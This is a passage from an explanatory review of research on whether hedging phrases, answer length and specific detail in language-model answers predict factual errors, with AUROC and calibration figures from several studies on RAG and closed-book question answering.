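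Qwen left out the hedge in two thirds of its answers, despite the instruction. One reason may be that the only hedge in the prompt's sample sentence is "as far as I know". The pattern puts that phrase in every answer, so a general word list that included it would flag every answer.

The phrases did carry information, since the system's score fell when Pham Van and Tran labeled every note "I am confident". The score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, dropped from 45.3 to 38.3 for Qwen and from 35.0 to 25.7 for Llama. But these hedges apply to the model's own knowledge, not to the retrieved facts. The table has no figures on whether the "according to the provided information" part is true, which is what a user of a RAG system mostly wants to know.

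### Hedges that nobody asked for

*Wrong with Confidence* measured hedging that the prompt did not request. Five open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions under a prompt that asked only for accurate and concise answers. The models had no passages to work from, and the researchers excluded questions that depend on one. Human raters marked each answer as right or wrong and coded its wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified or assertive ("definitely").

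Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a difference far too large to be chance.

The yes/no formula shows why this still makes a weak detector:

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.568

The models hedged wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones, but the gap between the two rates is under 14 percentage points. Hedge coverage, the share of wrong answers that were hedged, was 24.7%, so the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.62 even if the models had never hedged a right answer. About 200 of the 1,169 attempted answers were hedged. Checking those 200, or 17% of the answers, would find 25% of the errors, whereas checking a random 17% would find 17% of them.

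The published AUROC is slightly lower, at 0.56, because it uses all three levels of wording, splitting the unhedged answers into qualified and assertive ones. The drop suggests that the few assertive answers were wrong more often than the qualified ones.

Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super hedged 17.5%. These figures depend on what the raters counted as a hedge. They grouped answers containing "likely" or "generally" with plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" errors contained a weak hedge. Their agreement on wording was also only moderate at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 1 after they reread the definitions and scored the wording again.

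An audit before the analysis found that the raters had marked many requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers. The researchers reclassified 247 clarifications and refusals as abstentions, which do not count as errors. Counting them as errors could have made hedging look much more informative, because phrases like "I'm not sure" would have matched many of these supposed errors. Other studies of hedging differ on whether to count such responses as errors.

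The study also tested whether models hedge more when they have to guess. Each question had a complete version and a version with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which was not significant. The share of right answers with a hedge doubled, from 8.2% to 16.4%. The AUROC from the yes/no formula fell from 0.57 to 0.55, so hedging was a slightly weaker sign of error on the incomplete questions, where errors were more common. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the model's assumption or the missing detail.

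### What an instruction to hedge changes

Hedges can predict errors considerably better when the prompt asks for them. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the same closed-book questions under two prompts. The first asked for an answer of at most one sentence. The second also asked the model to convey any uncertainty about its answer "by precisely hedging".

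To turn wording into numbers, the researchers collected 10,000 sentences expressing different degrees of confidence and had crowd workers rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100. They trained a small language model on part of these ratings and tested it on sentences it had not seen. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same sentences. The test was easier than real use would be, because the researchers had discarded about three quarters of the ratings as careless or too far from the average, and people disagree about what hedges mean.

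These are some of the AUROCs on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short and difficult factual questions:

| Model | Hedging, no instruction | Hedging, with instruction | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
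| Average of all ten models | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Adding a one-sentence instruction raised the average from 0.56 to 0.68, and every model improved. Since the models, questions and scoring method stayed the same, this is good evidence that models have information about their own errors that their default wording leaves out. The effect varied greatly, with Claude Sonnet 4 gaining 0.20 and GPT-5 only 0.02. Letting GPT-5 reason longer before answering improved its hedging both with and without the instruction.

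On SimpleQA, elicited hedges were on average about as good as a stated number. Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings did better, scoring 0.73 on the eight models with reported results. On NQ-Open, a closed-book version of the Natural Questions dataset that Lathkar used, the stated number beat elicited hedging on all three models reported. The gap was large for GPT-5-mini (0.74 against 0.60) and small for the other two.

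Refusals may account for some of these results. Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence. A refusal can't match the answer key, so every refusal raises the AUROC, even if the wording of the remaining answers doesn't predict errors. GPT-5-mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA without instructions to hedge, but only 0.54 on the easier NQ-Open. More frequent refusals on the harder questions would produce that pattern. *Wrong with Confidence* excluded refusals, so its 0.56 and the uninstructed average of 0.56 do not measure quite the same thing.

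### A judge model and 80 sets of answers

The strongest result in favor of wording as a predictor of errors comes from a larger study by some of the same researchers, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025). It compared three confidence signals on 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law, and the models answered without retrieved passages.

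The researchers obtained all three signals with a single prompt. They asked the model for a short step-by-step explanation, the letter of its chosen option and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge if uncertain. They calculated token probability from the whole text. To score the wording, they deleted the stated confidence number and had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rate how certain the rest of the answer sounded, from 0 to 1. Their prompt for Maverick included examples, such as a score of 0.8 for an answer beginning with "I think" and 0 for "I don't know which episode you're referring to".

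Averaged over all the models, the judge's reading of the wording was better than both alternatives, by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE. The individual AUROCs show where that lead comes from:

| Model | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated number | Wording, read by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
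| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 84.1% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The lead is large for weak models and small or absent for many strong ones. Tao and colleagues found that many of the weak models' answers did not follow the instructions or expressed no uncertainty. The judge tended to give such answers low confidence, and many were wrong, so its scores for these models partly reflected badly written answers rather than hedging.

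Errors in the answers may also have influenced the judge's ratings. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, was given the question and the explanation, and it answered 78.7% of the same benchmark correctly when tested as one of the 80 models. Its prompt told it to rely only on the certainty expressed in the answer, but an obvious mistake could still have affected its rating. The researchers validated the judge on sentences such as one about a person who believes it "highly likely" that their boss owns a blue car, and it ranked the hedges sensibly. Those sentences have no checkable answer, so the test can't show whether the judge ignores mistakes it could detect.

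Other features of the study limit what it implies for RAG. The answer line contained only a letter, so any hedges had to appear in the explanation, which many RAG answers lack. The judge's scores separated right from wrong answers better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology, by more than 10% on average. RAG questions often ask for facts, which makes them more like the second group. The study also dropped 17% of responses on average because a program could not extract an answer or a confidence from them.

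### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

An operator who finds that answers with "probably" are right 60% of the time might send them all for a second check. That rule is only worth keeping if "probably" goes with about the same accuracy on next month's questions. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by defining a phrase's confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Can a banana get a virus?", and 20 were right, giving the phrase a confidence of 64.5%. With so few answers, the 95% interval is wide, from about 47% to 79%.

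The researchers repeated the calculation for seven models and seven datasets, including school mathematics, medical exams and legal cases. They prompted the models to include such phrases. For each model, they measured the accuracy of answers containing each phrase on one set of questions and used it to predict accuracy on another. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when both sets came from the same dataset and 17.7 points when they came from different datasets. The latter was slightly worse than the 16.6 points for numbers that the models stated directly.

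Part of the shift follows question difficulty. Answers containing a given phrase tended to be right more often on datasets where the model was right more often overall, with an average correlation of 0.76. This alone would not make the phrases useless for predicting errors. If accuracy on a harder dataset fell from 80% to 50% for answers with "probably" and from 95% to 70% for answers with "certainly", the order of the two phrases would be unchanged, and AUROC depends only on the order.

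But the ranking of phrases also changed between datasets, with an average Spearman correlation of only 0.21. The correlation stayed at 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases that appeared at least 100 times, so rare phrases don't explain the low correlation. An operator can't assume that answers with "pretty sure" will be more reliable than answers with "likely" on a new set of questions, even if they were on the old one.

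More accurate models were more consistent. The rank correlation was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.28 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.11 for Mistral-7B. Even the best of the seven models was far from stable. All seven date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

The GRACE results also suggest that findings from one model may not hold for another. The network that rated Qwen's notes separated true from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, but it reached only 0.66 to 0.69 on Llama's notes without retraining. Retraining it on Llama's notes restored the performance. Answers following "I believe" were right 42% of the time for Qwen and 51% for Llama, even though the same thresholds assigned the phrase for both models.

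### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they measured different kinds of hedging under different conditions.

| Study | Hedges | Wording scored by | Evidence supplied | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lathkar | Unelicited | Phrase lists and other features | Text passages | 0.48, for whether the graph helped |
| *Wrong with Confidence* | Unelicited | Human raters | None | 0.56 |
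| Tao and colleagues, ten models | Unelicited | Small trained model | None | 0.56 |
| Tao and colleagues, ten models | Elicited | Small trained model | None | 0.68 |
| Pham Van and Tran | Elicited, from a trained score | Four groups of phrases | Knowledge-graph facts | 0.62–0.63 |
| Tao and colleagues, 80 models | Elicited | Judge model | None | 0.60–0.79 |

The instruction to hedge has the clearest effect, because the ten-model study changed nothing else. Results from models told to hedge therefore can't predict the results for a product whose prompt never mentions uncertainty. The figure for such a product should be closer to 0.56 than to 0.68, and a prompt like Lathkar's, which asks for specific answers, may discourage hedging further.

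The effect of the scoring method is harder to isolate. The ten-model and 80-model studies used the same sentence to ask for hedges and tested some of the same models. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 0.71 on SimpleQA with the small trained model and 0.72 on MMLU-Pro with the judge. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.57 and 0.75, but in the second case it was judging its own answers. The questions and the form of the answers changed along with the scorer, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the judge. The small trained model came closer to human ratings of hedges than much larger models did. If a judge still predicts errors better, it is probably because it also responds to other features of the answer, such as a muddled explanation or the wrong format. That can be useful to an operator, but it is not evidence that the hedges themselves are reliable. A judge also needs a second model call for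 every answer, which removes some of the cost advantage of surface signals.

For RAG, the most important limitation of the favorable studies is that they gave the model no passages. In a closed-book test, the answer can only come from the model's own knowledge, so doubt about that knowledge applies to the answer too. With retrieval, the answer can come from a passage instead. On GRACE, Qwen could answer 294 of the 675 questions correctly without any evidence. When it answered those 294 in a single step from facts that contained a wrong answer, it was right only 8.2% of the time and wrong 72.4% of the time, mostly because it copied the wrong fact. A model can copy a clear but false statement without any sign of doubt, and a hedge about its memory would not reveal the error. None of these studies had a judge score elicited hedges in answers written from text passages, so the most favorable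 figures come from conditions that a RAG system does not share.

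## Answer length and specific detail as signs of error

Hedging words can only flag the wrong answers that contain them, and most wrong answers contain none. But every answer has a length, which a program can measure without interpreting words like "probably." If models write more when they are wrong, an operator could check the longest answers first.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) makes the strongest case for using answer length as a sign of error. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible" and supplied no passages, even for SQuAD, which normally includes them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference answer and labeled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as errors. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones,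 and their lengths varied more.

The table gives average AUROCs over the three datasets when the prompt included five sample answers. Perplexity comes from token probabilities, Eigenscore compares the model's internal representations of several answers, and semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Signal | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
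| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The length of a single answer predicted Mistral's errors better than perplexity and as well as Eigenscore, but for Llama it did worse than all three elaborate methods. Averaging length over ten answers improved prediction for both models but took about ten times as much computation.

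Refusals account for part of Llama's result. The sample answers in the prompt were one or two words long, whereas a refusal usually takes a full sentence. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals make up about 27% of its errors on that set. But refusals can't explain Mistral's result on TriviaQA, where it refused only 11 questions and answer length still predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

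Length also predicts errors when the model is given source text. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every unsupported statement in models' responses based on supplied documents. Across three older open-weight models, response length had an average AUROC of 0.69, level with the best of the 46 uncertainty measures in the study. For Llama-2-13B, it reached 0.75 and beat all of them. Among that model's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth contained an unsupported statement, as did 85% of the longest fifth. Within each fifth, however, length had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, so it barely helped identify which responses of similar length contained unsupported statements.

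Answer length and error can be linked in at least four ways. A model may pad its answer when it is unsure, and this is the only one of the four that reflects doubt about the particular answer. A longer answer also makes more claims that could be wrong, some scoring rules mark long answers down, and some kinds of question produce answers that are both longer and less accurate.

### Padding when the model is unsure

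Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call padding "verbosity compensation". It occurs when a model is told to be concise but gives a response that could be shortened without losing information. To detect it by counting tokens (words or pieces of words), they kept only questions whose reference answers had at most three tokens and treated any response with more than three as verbose.

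The tests covered 14 models and five sets of questions, four of which supply source text. NQ30 is the closest to RAG because it gives the model 30 documents, with the answer in the middle. The table shows average word recall against the reference answers.

| Questions | Source text | Concise | Verbose | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | A research paper | 62.8% | 42.4% | 20.3 |
| LongBench | Several documents, multi-hop | 50.5% | 41.9% | 8.7 |
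| NarrativeQA | A book or film script | 39.0% | 29.7% | 9.4 |
| NQ30 | 30 documents | 54.6% | 45.3% | 9.3 |
| MMLU | None | 65.8% | 53.1% | 12.7 |

Extra words can only raise recall, so the scoring rule did not create these gaps. For some models, the gap was reversed. Claude 3 Haiku's verbose answers scored 9 points higher than its concise ones on LongBench, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed a similar reversal on NarrativeQA.

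The gaps are noticeable, but they make verbosity only a weak detector of errors. If we treat recall as the chance of being right, flagging GPT-4o's verbose answers as errors gives an AUROC of 0.62 on Qasper and 0.54 on NQ30. The NQ30 figure is no better than the results for unelicited hedging.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models were more uncertain when they wrote longer answers, as measured by token probabilities or by disagreement between samples. They suggest that when no informative first word stands out, the model starts with a safe opening, such as a repetition of the question, and then has to finish the sentence. *The First Token Knows* (2026), a closed-book study, found only weak correlations (−0.11 to −0.25) between a model's confidence in the first token of its answer and the answer's length, so first-token confidence accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in length.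 On one of the two datasets, the correlation almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct.

Some verbose answers contain extra guesses or details rather than padding. When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", apparently listing several guesses to cover the right answer, which was bunny costumes. Another model, asked about the fastest 40-yard dash, named the wrong player and added his time. Word count doesn't distinguish these answers from ones that repeat the question.

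### More claims, more chances to be wrong

Suppose each claim in an answer has the same chance p of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A study of legal RAG systems closely fits this formula. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined answers to 317 questions about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a national civil code written in French. They split each answer into separate claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it.

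GPT-4 answered the GDPR questions with two retrievers. With BM25 it made 13.5 claims per answer, and with E5, which matches by meaning, it made 6.9. The share of hallucinated claims was almost the same, at 2.9% and 3.0%. But 30.9% of the longer answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, compared with 20.1% of the shorter ones. The formula predicts 33% and 19%, so the number of claims is enough to explain the difference.

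In a case like this, length predicts which answers contain an error, even though individual claims are no less reliable in longer answers. Of the 46 flawed answers that GPT-4 gave with BM25, 32 had a single hallucinated claim. Discarding one of these answers would lose a dozen good claims to remove one bad one, so checking claims separately makes more sense.

The link between length and error can disappear if the label also counts useful content. In a closed-book test of long answers, Agnimo and colleagues used a quality score that increased with both the accuracy of the claims and the number of supported claims. Length then had an AUROC of 0.49, about the same as chance.

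### A scoring rule that marks long answers wrong

*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of a correct answer that fails under automatic scoring. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model's answer is "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." As with the full sentence about Berlin, the extra words lower the score. Precision is 1/12 and recall is 1, so the word-overlap F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15.

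Many studies of error detection use ROUGE-L, a related score based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share, and label any answer below 0.3 as wrong. When the reference is one word, the two scores are identical, and a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1). A correct five-word answer therefore scores 0.33 and passes, but any longer one scores 0.29 or less and is labeled wrong. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

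Length predicts the labels from such a rule because it largely determines them. Without sample answers in the prompt, Mistral answered 39.0% of NQ-Open questions correctly when scored by GPT-4o-mini, but only 7.8% when scored by ROUGE-L. On those questions, length had an AUROC of 0.93 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini's, so roughly 70% of its apparent advantage over guessing came from the scoring rule.

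The researchers also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. Repeating each sentence four times raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.85 to 0.96 on NQ-Open.

The same distortion affects Lathkar's labels and one practical result that favors length. Zhang and colleagues built a system that kept a cheap model's concise answers and sent its verbose ones to a stronger model. At the same cost, this scored higher than sending answers at random. However, they measured the improvement with F1, so replacing a long correct answer with a short correct one would raise the score. The method may still catch errors, but the published scores don't show how many.

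### When the question decides the length

"Who wrote *Emma*?" takes two words to answer, while "How does the law define consent?" takes a paragraph and is easier to get wrong. Mixing the two kinds of question would make longer answers wrong more often, even if length had no connection with error among questions of the same kind.

Suppose a system gives short answers to 100 factual questions and gets 5 wrong, then writes a paragraph for each of 100 harder questions and gets 30 wrong. Of the 35 wrong answers, 86% are long, compared with 42% of the 165 right ones. By the yes/no formula, length has an AUROC of 0.72, which is as high as most of the results above. But in this example, length doesn't help decide which of the 100 paragraphs to check.

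How well length predicts errors can depend heavily on the mix of questions. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 over all questions but only 0.45 on targeted questions, which have short answers. The task is far from RAG, but the mix of tasks could also affect RAGTruth's 0.69, which pools question answering with document summaries and with descriptions written from structured data. An operator whose system answers only short factual questions can't count on matching that figure.

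### Why one threshold fails across systems

Models differ in how much they usually write. An answer with 16 claims is unusually long for a model that typically makes eight, but may be below average for another model. The legal study compares length across systems.

| Retriever and model | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claims hallucinated | GDPR: answers affected | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claims hallucinated | Civil code: answers affected |
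|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
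| E5, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |

GPT-5 with BM25 wrote the longest answers on both bodies of law and had the lowest share of hallucinated claims. A rule that flags long answers would have flagged this system most often. Llama with E5 wrote about half as much on the GDPR, and nearly half of its answers contained a hallucinated claim. Das and colleagues conclude that length alone can't explain the higher error rates of the open-weight models.

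The GPT systems' advantage is less consistent when errors are counted per answer rather than per claim. On the GDPR with BM25, 30.9% of GPT-4's answers contained errors, compared with 20.1% of Mixtral's, although GPT-4 was slightly more accurate per claim. With E5, GPT-5 did worse than Mixtral by both measures on both bodies of law.

Across the eight systems, the rank correlation between claims per answer and the share of affected answers is effectively zero, at about −0.1 on the GDPR and −0.05 on the civil code. The study then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. On these, the correlations were about 0.8 and 0.5, so systems that made more claims per answer tended to have more affected answers. These figures are rough because there are so few systems, but they show that a comparison between systems can change with the set of questions.

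Length can still predict errors well within a single model. In *HalluCXR*, its AUROC was 0.90 for Gemini 3 Flash alone and 0.88 for LLaVA-NeXT alone, compared with 0.78 for all models together. One reason for the drop was BiomedCLIP, whose outputs were short and often wrong. It raised the error rate in the shortest fifth of all responses to 59%, compared with 35% in the next fifth. The rate then climbed to 97% in the longest fifth. Operators who use length should therefore compare each answer's length with the same model's usual length for that kind of question, and reset this baseline after changing the model, the retriever or the prompt.

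### Specific detail

Specific detail could make an answer either more or less likely to be wrong. More detailed answers should be wrong more often if we consider only how much they claim. "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" can only be true if "Einstein was born in 1879" is also true, so the vaguer statement is at least as likely to be right. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) measured the size of this effect by asking models when well-known people were born and died. Ministral 3 3B, a small model answering from memory, was right 38.4% of the time, and the same answers were right 74.5% of the time when the researchers shortened the dates to the year.

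But a model may also give a vague answer because it lacks the information. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, one model in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* answered, "It is very large." That answer has no names or numbers and would be scored as wrong against an answer key. Lathkar's detector relies on this second pattern. If both patterns occur in the same set of answers, they can cancel each other out.

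Specificity could be informative if models left out details they were likely to get wrong. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) tested Google's PaLM models and found that they often gave more detail than they could reliably get right. A model that can reliably give only the year may still supply a day and a month.

Fabricated details also look like real ones. *FactNet* (2026) sorted wrong answers to closed-book questions and found that 34% confused one entity with a related one, 28% gave the wrong date, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and 24% gave a wrong value in the correct units. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) compared model errors with human ones and found that models often replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former Japanese prime minister with another, and that most wrong numbers had as many digits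 as the right ones. Such substitutions leave the share of names and numerals almost unchanged, and in Lathkar's university example the wrong founding year is as specific as the right one.

Few studies have directly measured how well specificity predicts errors. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) did so in *Beyond Binary Detection*, comparing 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers to questions about company filings. They found that 71.1% of the hallucinated answers contained a number, compared with 66.9% of the faithful ones. The presence of a number has an AUROC of 0.52 as a predictor of hallucination.

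Even that small difference may be due to length. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0, so the hallucinated ones had more room for a number and may have contained fewer numbers per word. The differences in length and in the use of numbers may also reflect how the benchmark was built. A language model wrote the hallucinated answers for it on purpose, and none was shorter than 28 words, while some faithful answers were a single word.

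It is still unknown whether specificity alone predicts errors that a RAG system makes naturally, because none of these studies tests this. Lathkar's results don't answer the question because even the simplest version of that detector combined specificity with hedging.

Specificity is difficult to measure once answers go beyond dates and places. Ellinger and Groh asked two people which answer in each of 200 pairs was more finely detailed, and they agreed on 68% of the pairs. On the pairs that people could rank, a program designed to measure detail matched the final human labels with a kappa of only 0.26. A word count did better, at 0.38, and combining it with the program gave 0.48. Longer answers are not always more specific, but a study of specificity needs to control for length before concluding that detail predicts errors.

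## Experiments that change the retrieved passages

Most tests so far compare answers to different questions, so a long or hedged answer may reflect a difficult question rather than poor evidence. Researchers can separate the two by asking the same question twice and changing only the passages. If wording depends on the quality of the evidence, an answer written from worse passages should sound less certain. Otherwise, researchers can't use wording to detect the errors that start with bad retrieval, which made up between a third and three quarters of all errors in the published counts.

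### Clear and ambiguous sources

Algoverse's *BLUFF-1000* applies this test to hedging. The benchmark has 500 questions on subjects such as law, finance and public health. Each question comes with a clear set of sources and an ambiguous set, so a model answers it twice and produces 1,000 answers in total. Each set has its own reference answer, worded to match the certainty that the sources justify. In a sample entry from the project's code repository, *BLUFF-1000 Benchmark* (2025), the question is about the remission rate in a drug trial. The answer is 45%, a human reader's confidence is 0.6 and the fitting hedge is "Likely".

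The benchmark measures hedge precision, the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and hedge recall, the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge. Hedge recall is the same as hedge coverage. The Verbal Uncertainty Index is the F1 score of the two measures. The Ambiguity Sensitivity Index compares the answers from the two sets of sources and is higher for models that lower their confidence and hedge more when the sources are ambiguous.

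*BLUFF-1000* tested seven models and found that hedging did not match the quality of the sources in any of them. Its abstract describes these observations as "initial indications" of a mismatch and calls them "not definitive".

The F1 score depends on how many answers are wrong, which is one reason for caution. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which hedges 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, gets 20 of 100 answers wrong with clear sources and 50 of 100 wrong with ambiguous ones. The last column describes a model that hedges every answer.

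| | Clear sources | Ambiguous sources | Ambiguous sources, all answers hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Hedged answers | 14 | 20 | 100 |
| Hedge precision | 43% | 75% | 50% |
| Hedge recall | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| F1 of the two | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The model's F1 rises from 0.35 to 0.43 although it is no better at choosing which answers to hedge. The model that hedges every answer gets the highest F1, even though its hedges carry no information. The number of hedged answers also rises from 14 to 20, but only because there are more errors to hedge. This effect makes models look more sensitive to their sources than they are, so it can't explain why the seven models seemed insensitive.

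According to the repository, even the standard prompts ask the model for its confidence, and other versions ask for careful calibration or for uncertainty. A product whose prompt doesn't mention uncertainty could therefore behave differently.

The benchmark counts an answer as a refusal when the model's confidence is below a threshold set at the 15th percentile. If that percentile comes from the model's own answers, about 15% of them will count as refusals however cautious the model is. Only the split of those refusals between clear and ambiguous sources would then be informative.

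### A correct passage next to misleading or useless ones

In the NOVA study, Liu and colleagues controlled the passages more tightly, but they measured stated numerical confidence instead of hedges. They asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason step by step, answer, and state their confidence from 0% to 100%. They first tested the models with ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

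| Model | ECE, BM25 | ECE, Contriever | AUROC, BM25 | AUROC, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.423 | 0.571 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.448 | 0.454 | 0.657 | 0.672 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.613 |

A model that always states 90% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.4. The averages combine widely different values. ECE was between 0.17 and 0.27 on the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, where a guess is right about half the time, and between 0.57 and 0.76 on the multi-hop questions of Bamboogle.

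This confidence was sometimes much too high, but it still separated correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well. On Natural Questions with Contriever, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an ECE of 0.488 and an AUROC of 0.754.

To find out what retrieval contributed, Liu and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write contradictory (counterfactual), related and irrelevant passages for each question. Two models answered questions from Natural Questions and Bamboogle, first with one correct passage and then with that passage plus two of Gemini's, both of the same kind.

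| Added to the correct passage | Stated confidence | Fall in AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | Fall in AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contradictory passages | About the same | 9.1% | 16.1% |
| Two related passages | Higher | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| Two irrelevant passages | Higher | 8.6% | 15.7% |

Contradictory passages harmed calibration the most, raising ECE by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model, while average confidence barely changed. When a model is overconfident at every level, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so if ECE rises while confidence stays the same, accuracy must have fallen. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.2 if it is right 70% of the time, and 0.45 if contradictory passages reduce its accuracy to 45%.

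Useless passages made the models more confident, even though they contained nothing that helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra text gives a model false certainty. The fairest comparison for two contradictory passages is therefore two useless ones, since both add the same number of passages. By that comparison, contradiction lowered confidence. The models seem to have reacted to the conflict, but only enough to cancel the increase in confidence from the extra text.

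The task may be easier or harder with real retrieval. In this experiment, the contradictory passages outnumbered the correct one two to one, and a language model had written them to mislead. But every test set included a correct passage, which an ordinary retriever often fails to find.

These results are only indirect evidence about hedges, because a model's stated confidence and its hedging can behave differently. In the ten-model study by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5's stated numbers predicted errors much better than its elicited hedges did, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. A model that keeps stating 90% confidence when its sources disagree might still write "sources differ" in the answer, but the NOVA experiment did not check for such phrases.

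Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, measured certainty from the probability a model gave each answer option, without using its wording. They turned questions from eight datasets into multiple-choice form and ran eight RAG methods on them. They then applied conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of options instead of one, with a larger set meaning more uncertainty. In one version, the set includes every option whose probability is above a cutoff, and the researchers choose the cutoff on practice questions so that the set contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate. If the cutoff is 0.15 and the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the set has two options.

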